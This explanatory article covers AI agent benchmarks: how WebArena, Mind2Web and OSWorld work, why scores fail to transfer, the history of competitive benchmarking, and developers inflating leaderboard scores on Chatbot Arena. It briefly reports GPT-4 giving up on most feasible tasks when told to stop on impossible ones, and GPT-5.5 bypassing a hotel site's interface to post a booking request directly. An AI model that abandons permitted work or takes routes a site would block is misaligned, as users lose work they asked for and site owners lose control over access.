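# AI agent benchmarks: how leaderboards drive progress and how far their results carry over to changing websites and tools

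## What do agent benchmarks measure, and what is transfer?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as clicking, typing or calling other programs, to complete a task. Developers compare agents on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an environment to do them in and a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, researchers use them to decide which methods work, and people choosing an agent rely partly on its rank. These uses all depend on transfer, which means that the score carries over, at least roughly, to tasks and websites outside the benchmark.

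### One task, from instruction to verdict

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, the code-sharing site GitLab and a discussion forum modelled on Reddit. One task is "Post to ask 'whether I need a car in NYC'". The agent starts out logged in to the forum, which has 95 subforums and about 127,000 posts.

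A model can't open a web page by itself. It needs a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), the software that shows it the environment, carries out its actions and sets its limits. On each turn, WebArena's harness sends the model the instruction, the address of the current page, the open tabs, the previous action and a text outline of the page in which every button and text box has a number. The model replies with one action, such as "click [1582]", and the harness performs the click and sends back the new page. In a successful run on the car question, the model would open the New York subforum, start a new post, type the question, submit it and issue the action "stop". The harness ends a run after 30 steps, or earlier if the model repeats the same action more than three times on an unchanged page or produces three invalid actions in a row.

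The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed the task. Here it's a few lines of code that find the newest post and check whether its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". If both are true, the agent passes, regardless of the steps it took. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent passes. The best GPT-4 agent in 2023 had a success rate of 14.41%, while five computer science students had a rate of 78.24% on a sample of 170 tasks. Later agents have come much closer to the human figure.

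The grader only approximates what it is meant to test. For example, it would pass a post saying "I sold a car in NYC" and fail one asking "Do I need a car in New York?"

An agent's score also depends on how the model is set up. Zhou and colleagues first ran GPT-4 with an instruction to stop if a task looked impossible, since a few WebArena tasks are. GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, and its success rate was 11.70%. Deleting that instruction raised its success rate to 14.41% on the same tasks. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

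### Recorded pages, copied sites and the live web

WebArena is a sandbox benchmark: the tester hosts the websites and can reset them. Restarting a site from its stored image takes at most about a minute and restores exactly the same posts, orders and users, so two agents tested a year apart face the same forum. Zhou and colleagues avoided real sites because CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes in content would make comparisons unfair. The drawback is limited variety. A full replica of a modern website is hard to build, so a sandbox has only a handful of sites, and they don't change over time as real sites do.

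Static-trace benchmarks are simpler to run. *Mind2Web* (2023) uses saved pages and the recorded actions of people who did tasks on real websites. At each step, the tester gives the agent a saved page and the human's actions so far, and asks for the next action. A step is correct if the agent picks an acceptable element and the right operation, and a task succeeds only if every step is correct. The results are easy to repeat, but they measure agreement with a recorded person, which is only loosely the same as completing the task. They can understate an agent's ability, because an agent that reaches the goal by another route fails. They can also overstate it, because every step starts from the human's correct history and the agent never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

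A live benchmark runs on real public websites in their current state, so its tasks can break when the sites change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 tasks from *Mind2Web* and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. Their own live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They promise to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty, which keeps the benchmark usable but means that scores from different years come from partly different tests. Changes to websites also make grading harder. A rule tied to a page's address breaks when the site's owner changes the address, so live benchmarks often rely on human reviewers or on an AI model acting as judge. The judge that Xue and colleagues built agreed with people on about 85% of verdicts.

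Tests on live websites use real pages, but their tasks aren't a fair sample of what people do online, partly because any order an agent places there is real. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), an early live evaluation, used only tasks without a login, and the researchers watched the agent so that they could stop it from placing an order. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes purchases and bookings. The agent fills in everything on the live site, and the researchers' software blocks the final request before it reaches the company's server. *ClawBench* still excludes tasks that require a code sent by phone or a government ID.

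### Level transfer and rank transfer

Suppose three agents score 80%, 70% and 60% on a leaderboard, and 55%, 45% and 35% in a new setting. Every score has dropped by 25 points, so level transfer, where scores stay about the same, has failed badly. Rank transfer is still perfect because the agents are in the same order. More generally, the order stays the same whenever the new scores are an increasing linear function of the old ones.

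Something similar happened in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the main image recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed. A model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. The top model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third.

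Ndzomga (2026) reports a similar but narrower finding for agents in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which tested on eight agent benchmarks how well results on some of the tasks predict results on all of them. With the best choice of tasks, the predicted ranking stayed close to the true one throughout, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Predicted scores were less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest case, but 65% for agents whose harness had not been used to fit the prediction. Ndzomga concludes that ranking agents is more defensible than estimating their absolute ability. But every comparison was made within a single benchmark, so the results provide evidence about new harnesses and new agents, but little about new websites.

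The conclusion also holds only if the distortion affects all agents equally. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a task's difficulty can change a ranking only if the task is harder for some agents than for others. They estimated how reliably nine benchmarks rank systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the differences in score are lasting. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models, averaged over harnesses. A leaderboard can therefore rank two products correctly and still be a poor guide to which company has the better model.

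Researchers can also test rank transfer directly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, proposes ranking agents on all but one group of tasks, then checking whether the order holds on the group left out. For example, the test could show whether a ranking from chillers carries over to hydraulic pumps.

Rank transfer is enough for choosing between two agents, but deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised requires level transfer, because even the top-ranked agent may fail too often.

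### Splitting the gap into parts

The transfer gap is the difference between an agent's benchmark score and its success rate in the setting of interest. A gap of 25 points could come from a lucky run, a bad grader, or an agent that fails on unfamiliar pages, and each needs a different response. Recht and colleagues used intermediate quantities between the old and new test results to split their own gap into three parts, due to models having adapted to the old test, a change in the kind of images, and chance in drawing the sample.

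The same method works for agents. An evaluator can set up a series of settings between the leaderboard and real use, changing one thing at a time, and measure the success rate in each. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

| Setting | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best run, as posted on the leaderboard | 80% | |
| Average over many runs | 76% | −4 |
| Same runs, graded correctly | 78% | +2 |
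| New tasks of the same kind, same sandbox | 71% | −7 |
| Same kind of task on live websites | 60% | −11 |
| The same websites six months later, in use | 55% | −5 |

Developers can raise an agent's score without improving the agent by running a benchmark several times and posting the best result, because agents behave differently each time, even from an identical start. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), an analysis of 60,000 runs, reports that a single-run score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is chosen. The variation can be much larger on small benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one agent's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 when it was rerun with nothing changed, a difference of two tasks out of 15.

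*Grading error* can raise or lower a score, and it adds two points to the invented agent's. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Lenient graders raise scores instead. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, repaired graders that didn't match their instructions, and replaced the kind of text matching used to grade the car question.

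*New tasks of the same kind.* This row includes the effects of adaptive overfitting: when developers repeatedly use a benchmark's scores to guide their work, some of their gains may hold only on those particular tasks. It also includes drops that occur because the new tasks happen to be harder than the old ones. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop they found to slightly harder images, because newer models, which had had more chance to adapt to the old test, lost less accuracy than older ones.

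Under live conditions, an agent faces obstacles that the sandbox lacks, such as bot checks, identity verification and each company's own rules for form entries. A fair measurement of transfer keeps task type and difficulty the same, which is hard when the websites differ.

*Later changes to the site.* On the live web, a site's design, its content and the tasks that are still possible all change together. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) separates design from the other two by building three websites in six versions each, modelled on different eras of web design, with the same 231 goals and the same data in every version. If an agent does worse on one version than on another, the difference is therefore due to the version.

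The size of each part of the split can depend on the order of the steps. If bot checks and a redesign would both defeat the agent on the same tasks, those failures are counted under whichever comes first in the table. Measuring a small part reliably also takes many tasks. With 100 tasks and one run each, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the drop in the last row could be due to chance alone.

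### Succeeding every time

An average success rate leaves out whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced a measure for this called pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If there are N tasks and p_i is the chance of success on task i, then

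pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_N^k) / N

For k = 1 this is the ordinary success rate.

Two hypothetical agents both average 75%, so they tie on a leaderboard. Agent A has a 75% chance of completing each task, while agent B always completes three quarters of the tasks and never completes the rest. A's pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, is 0.75^8, or about 10%, while B's is still 75%. These are the two extremes, since an agent with an average success rate of s always has a pass^k between s^k and s. OpenAI's gpt-4o averaged about 61% on the retail tasks of *τ-bench* in 2024, with a pass^8 of about 25%. An equal chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of 2%, so there must have been a good number of tasks that it completed almost every time.

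Nobody knows the true p_i, so testers estimate it from repeated trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task, Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With six successes in eight trials and k = 2, both trials succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, or 54%. Squaring 6/8 instead gives 56%, and this method gives estimates that are too high on average.

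Whether A or B is the better agent depends on the consequences of a failure. If the user can see that an attempt failed and try again, A is better, because it will almost certainly complete any task at least once in eight tries, while B will fail a quarter of the tasks however many times it tries. If a failed attempt sends a refund to the wrong customer, B is safer, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

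## How have competitive benchmarks shaped AI progress?

Researchers competed for scores on shared tests long before there were AI agents. The practice took hold in American speech recognition research in the 1980s, partly to win back distrustful funders. In 1966, a committee under the engineer John Pierce had published a report on machine translation that led the US government to cut most of its funding for the field. In 1969, Pierce also attacked speech recognition as a field with many promises and little evidence. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, returned to speech in the mid-1980s, it built its programme around measurement.

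### The common task method

DARPA gave every team the same training recordings and kept others back. The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, scored each team's system on the hidden recordings. One of the first collections, Resource Management, held spoken requests for information about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said.

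In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework and gives it three parts: public training data, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee that automatically scores their entries on data they can't see. He credits it with much of machine learning's success. He also cites the linguist Mark Liberman's observation that error rates in these contests tend to fall by a fairly steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. A team can only accumulate small improvements if it can detect them, which requires a fixed test and an objective score. Donoho's later essay *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) adds shared code to the list, because a team that can quickly rerun the leading entry can build on it.

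Why should one hidden test set be enough for a whole field? The computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes up this question in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). The textbook answer is a formula. If k models take a test of n items, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model's score lies within

√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 points for a single model and only 2.3 points for a thousand, because k enters through its logarithm.

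The formula assumes that nobody used earlier test scores to design the models, but everybody does in a contest that runs for years. Hardt argues that benchmarks stayed useful anyway because a competition only needs to rank the models correctly. In the ImageNet retest, for example, the models' ranking changed far less than their scores.

Agent benchmarks still use shared tasks and automatic scoring but have mostly dropped the hidden test. WebArena and OSWorld published their tasks together with the graders, and developers usually run the tests themselves and announce the result.

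### ImageNet in 2012

The best-known success of competitive benchmarking is the ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest. Entrants trained systems on 1.2 million labelled photographs to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, and the organisers counted an answer as right if the correct category was among a system's five guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a large neural network trained for about a week on two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features.

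Most vision researchers had considered neural networks a dead end. The competition's results were harder to ignore than a paper reporting good results on the authors' own data, because every entrant had the same photographs and the organisers did the scoring. Within two years nearly all the serious entries were neural networks, and in 2015 the winner's error rate was 3.6%, below a trained human labeller's 5.1%.

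### From toy web pages to whole computers

Tests for agents that use websites began with MiniWoB, which Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues introduced in *World of Bits* (2017). It consists of 100 web pages, each only 160 pixels wide, with tasks such as clicking a named button or choosing a date. Five years later, a DeepMind agent matched average human performance on an extended version. It had learned first from 2.4 million demonstrations by 77 people and then by trial and error.

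By then other groups were building harder tests. WebShop (2022) is a mock shop with 1.18 million real products. The first agents tested on it bought the right item 29% of the time, compared with 59% for expert humans. Mind2Web followed in 2023, and the best of the first models tested on it got every step right on about 5% of tasks.

On WebArena, the best success rate rose from GPT-4's 14.41% in July 2023 to 58.1% for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. OpAgent reached 71.6% by early 2026, about seven points below the human rate.

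Better harnesses account for part of that rise. In *SteP* (2023), Paloma Sodhi and colleagues raised GPT-4's success rate to 33.5% without changing the model, by writing separate instructions for recurring subtasks and letting GPT-4 call them when needed. Further training also contributed. *WebRL* (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, inside the WebArena sites on new tasks generated from its failures, which raised its success rate on a subset of 165 WebArena tasks from 4.8% to 42.4%. General models improved too. DevStyler gives OpenAI's OSWorld figures as 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, released about three months later.

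### OSWorld and its replacement

*OSWorld*, released in April 2024 by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, extended testing from websites to the whole computer. Its 369 tasks involve real programs such as spreadsheets, mail and image editors. The best model at launch completed 12.24% of them, compared with 72.36% for people. The people tested were computer science students who hadn't used the programs before, so an experienced user would score well above the human figure.

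OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent reached 38.1% on OSWorld in January 2025. A repaired version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, came out that July with fixes for more than 300 task bugs, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks agents. Scores from before and after the repair therefore come from slightly different tests. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) dates the first score above the human baseline to December 2025, when an open-source harness called Agent S reached 72.6% by making several attempts at each task and having a model choose the best one. On 5 March 2026, GPT-5.4 became the first general-purpose model to pass the baseline, according to Future Humanism (2026).

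By June the test was saturated, meaning top systems scored so high that it could no longer distinguish them. A table in R&D World (2026) lists four Claude models between 83.4% and 85.4%. With 369 tasks and one run each, a score near 84% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the order of those four could easily be due to chance. Scores have risen since. On 7 August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading agent, from the company Intelligence Indeed, at 90.2%.

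The same lab and its collaborators had already published a successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first version. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, matching receipts in a mailbox to charges at a bank, and finding an employee number in an old report. While it is working, a new email changes what it should claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another AI model. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. No model in the paper's breakdown completed any task that takes a person more than about two and three quarter hours.

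By late August the reported scores were 62.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 73% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular. The best reported figure had more than tripled in two months, but the figures use different metrics. *OSWorld 2.0*'s grader checks an average of 27 points per task, such as whether the claim has the right amount and account code. The primary metric is full completion, the share of tasks on which every check passes. The partial score is the average share of credit earned per task. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checks on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full completion rate of zero.

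The 20.6% is Opus 4.8's full completion rate, and its partial score in the same runs was 54.8%. The 62.6% and the 73% are both partial scores, according to Steel.dev, which tracks agent results. OpenAI published no full completion rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, measured 27.34% in its own test and lists the result on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The partial score in that test was 62.72%, close to OpenAI's. Sai's full completion rate was 28.25%, so the best reported score for these two agents on the primary metric, full completion, was about eight points above the June figure of 20.6%.

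| Agent | Who ran it | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not published | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline subset | not published | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
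| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 31.43% | 68.31% |

The metric is easy to mistake for a success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement labels it correctly in the results table, but the running text describes the model only as "scoring 72.6%". Cross went further and called Sai's 73% a success rate, which would mean that roughly three quarters of tasks need no human help, when the true share was a little over a quarter.

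Partial credit is useful because it distinguishes an agent that did most of an expense claim from one that did nothing, and Steel.dev ranks by it for that reason. The research group Epoch AI charts full completion, which is the relevant measure for someone who wants the claim filed. The choice of measure changes the models' order as well as their scores. In the paper, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%, but well behind on full completion, 13.0% to 18.2%.

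The highest full completion rate as of 5 December 2026 is Snorkel AI's 44.33% for Claude Opus 5. I would treat it with some caution because the same leaderboard has a second Opus 5 entry, at the same effort setting, of 31.43%, with no explanation for the difference.

A single run over all 108 tasks can't produce 44.33% (48 completed tasks would give 44.44%), so the score must be an average of several runs or exclude some tasks. Steel.dev also warns that the benchmark's August release changed tasks and grading, and that results from different releases appear side by side. Full completion has clearly risen since June, to somewhere between 31% and 44%. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have no entry yet.

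There is also some dispute about which skill the new test measures. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) points out that agents often bypass the screen. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address where the site sends bookings, and sent one there directly. Steelman Labs sells a product for operating interfaces, so it has a reason to object, but the paper's own analysis also found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests. Whether this matters depends on the use. A customer may not care how the room was booked, but many real websites would block such a request.

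### The cycle speeds up

OSWorld's history is typical. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the same sequence on phones, where specialised agents saturated AndroidWorld's simpler tasks and researchers responded with MobileWorld, whose 201 tasks are longer and involve several apps. In June 2026 the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, was 88%. The best score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 3.0 is 42.7%, and versions 4.0 and 4.1 are already out.

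In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Simon Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Scores on many of them quickly approached the ceiling, and many others were never widely used.

Each replacement benchmark resets the scale. A fall from 83% to 20.6% does not show that agents got worse, because the designers chose tasks that existing agents would find hard. These resets also mean that no single benchmark records progress over a long period. Agents took about five years to reach human level on MiniWoB and 20 months on OSWorld, but the tests differ too much for those two numbers alone to show that progress has accelerated.

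### Did the benchmarks cause the progress?

Rising scores on a benchmark are weak evidence that the benchmark caused progress. Better general models would score higher on OSWorld, for example, even if no developer had ever looked at it.

ImageNet is a stronger case, because one result visibly changed what other researchers worked on. But neural networks were also succeeding elsewhere. In 2011 a Swiss team's network beat people at recognising traffic signs, and by 2012 neural networks had cut error rates in speech recognition. Vision researchers would probably have adopted them without ImageNet, perhaps a few years later. Those other successes also came on shared tests, however, so they are stronger evidence against the importance of one contest than against the usefulness of benchmarks in general.

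Benchmarks also supply data and environments for training. ImageNet provided the more than one million labelled photographs that the 2012 network needed, and WebArena provided websites where WebRL's agent could fail thousands of times without harm. These resources clearly caused some of the progress, but they would have done so without a public ranking.

The best evidence that ranking itself drives progress is historical. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson use interviews and an analysis of publications to argue that DARPA's turn to benchmarks helped create the conditions for deep learning. Newcomers could contribute without years of theory because they could use the score to judge whether an idea worked, and funders could see what they were paying for. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the history of one field, and computing power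 also grew enormously over the same decades.

The evidence for agents is thinner. XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, credits the benchmark with a "driving impact on the community" in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) and points to its use by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies quoted OSWorld scores when they launched their first computer-using agents, so they shared a measure of progress, but both had commercial reasons to build such agents anyway. Nobody has compared progress on similar skills with and without a popular benchmark, so the size of the effect is unknown.

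### Research on a few datasets

If benchmarks steer research, it matters how many there are and who makes them. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues, found that from 2015 to 2020 work in most research areas became more concentrated on fewer datasets, with language processing a partial exception. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Koch and Peterson think this does lasting harm because researchers choose methods that add a point this year over ones that might succeed in ten years, and stop exploring alternatives to ever larger neural networks.

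One argument for concentrating on a few benchmarks is that it lets teams compare results. If a hundred teams each use a different dataset, they learn little from one another's scores. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that leaderboards have "accelerated iteration and competition". They also criticize fragmentation, with each test using its own scoring rules and scripts, and warn of selective reporting.

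Another reply is that concentration on ImageNet did little harm. For *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with very different images and categories, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, so the field's focus on that dataset had not led it to pick designs that were good only there. But the experiment could include only existing designs, so it doesn't address Koch and Peterson's worry about designs that were never developed.

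Agent developers have more tests to choose from, and Snorkel AI alone hosts about twenty leaderboards. But developers' launch announcements keep citing the same few tests, including OSWorld, Terminal-Bench and the web research test BrowseComp. The tasks in these benchmarks can reflect the choices of very few people. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, after learning unfamiliar professions from online videos, documentation and their own experiments with the software. The team also got good tasks from interviewing professionals, but found the interviews too expensive to use for more than a small fraction of the benchmark.

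## What do leaderboards reward developers for doing?

A top score brings a developer praise, downloads, citations and the trust of the public and of institutions, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). Rankings have also become a business. Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and started selling detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other companies in September 2025. By June 2026 this service was bringing in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*. These figures show strong demand for evaluation, but they don't measure how many customers a developer gains from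 a higher rank.

### Researchers distrust rankings and use them anyway

Academics also care about rankings because their reviewers do. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers, including three who work on language processing. All three said that peer reviewers expect a comparison with the highest-scoring models. One interviewee's reviewers had asked why a project didn't use larger models, which a university budget couldn't cover. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure.

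Seven of the eight knew that companies can tune models to fixed benchmarks, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' advice to choose their own models. Rankings still helped some of them narrow the choice. One described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight people both distrusted and used leaderboards. That number seems too high, since five of them had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the paper's own tally is six. All eight also preferred rankings based on human votes to rankings based on fixed tests. The interviewer had just shown them examples of both, so for some this was probably a first impression.

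Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they suggest how a ranking can matter even to people who don't believe it. If those people use it to draw up a shortlist, developers still gain by getting onto the list.

### The best of ten equal versions

Posting the best of several runs inflates a score, and so does posting the best of several versions of an agent. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 60%, and the developer runs each of them once on 300 tasks. The standard error of each score is

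√(0.6 × 0.4 / 300) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The best version should therefore score about 64.4%, and the extra 4.4 points are luck. With two versions the expected gain is 1.6 points, and with a hundred it is 7.1.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all the versions face the same 300 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together. Every score is then too high, but no version gains on the others. Only luck that the versions don't share gives the winner an extra boost. If the errors of every pair of versions have correlation ρ, the expected boost is

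4.4 × √(1 − ρ)

points, which is 3.1 points for ρ = 0.5 and 1.4 points for ρ = 0.9.

The same thing happens when different companies compete, since the leader of a close contest was probably lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from research on auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks.

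Xu and colleagues estimate how much luck contributes to the top score on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. To simulate new versions of that test, they draw 268 of its tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and rank all 173 systems again on the drawn tasks. The winner of a draw tends to score higher on those tasks than on the full 500. They average this excess over 5,000 draws, then scale it down because a smaller test is noisier. Each draw keeps all the systems' results on a task together, so the estimate takes correlated errors into account.

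Two equally good systems rarely get exactly the same score, and full-size draws would make the accidental gap between them look partly real. The draws are smaller than the real test so that random variation outweighs the gap.

In a snapshot from February 2026, two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. Thirteen systems were too close to the top to separate reliably. If those 13 were equally good and had independent errors, the top score would be about 3 points too high. The correction is only 0.9 points, presumably because the systems tend to fail the same tasks and aren't all equally good. That is still larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025.

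| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.78% | 82.93% |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 69.00% | 65.93% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.20% | 78.30% |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.81% | 79.71% |

Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winners' scores were too high by about 2.4 points on average before the correction, and off by about 0.7 points after it.

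The correction only works for systems that appear on the leaderboard. If a developer tests 30 versions and submits one, the calculation leaves out the other 29, and outsiders may not know they existed.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden testing comes from Arena, which was then called Chatbot Arena or LMArena. It mainly ranked chat models, but developers of agents have the same incentive. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i such that

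P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The published score is a rescaled logarithm of this strength. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It reports that some developers tested many unreleased versions under code names and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard, and 43 counting the separate ranking for images. Google had ten, and no university lab had any. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that visitors rarely saw Cohere's model.

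They also submitted one Cohere model twice, under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Private testing also lets developers collect the requests that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, with an AI model as the judge. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy whose training data was 70% from Arena won 49.9%. The gain was specific to the kind of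 request that Arena's visitors make, since the second copy did slightly worse than the first on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (65.9% against 66.5%).

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It also says that LMArena's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted that policy on his blog in April. But the response promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, so the earlier one evidently hadn't made this clear.

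LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. A stronger objection is that an AI judge decided the ArenaHard comparisons in the training experiment, so they don't show how much human voters' ratings would have changed.

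The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions added about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about the versions. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. LMArena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so the simulated versions must have differed in quality or received few votes. How much real versions differ isn't public.

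### Llama 4 and the new rules

Meta's testing had caused a dispute before the study came out. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed this was the model they could download. The public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

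LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests and added the public version of the model to the ranking. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, and its spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in a later interview cited by Branford and Kraft that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

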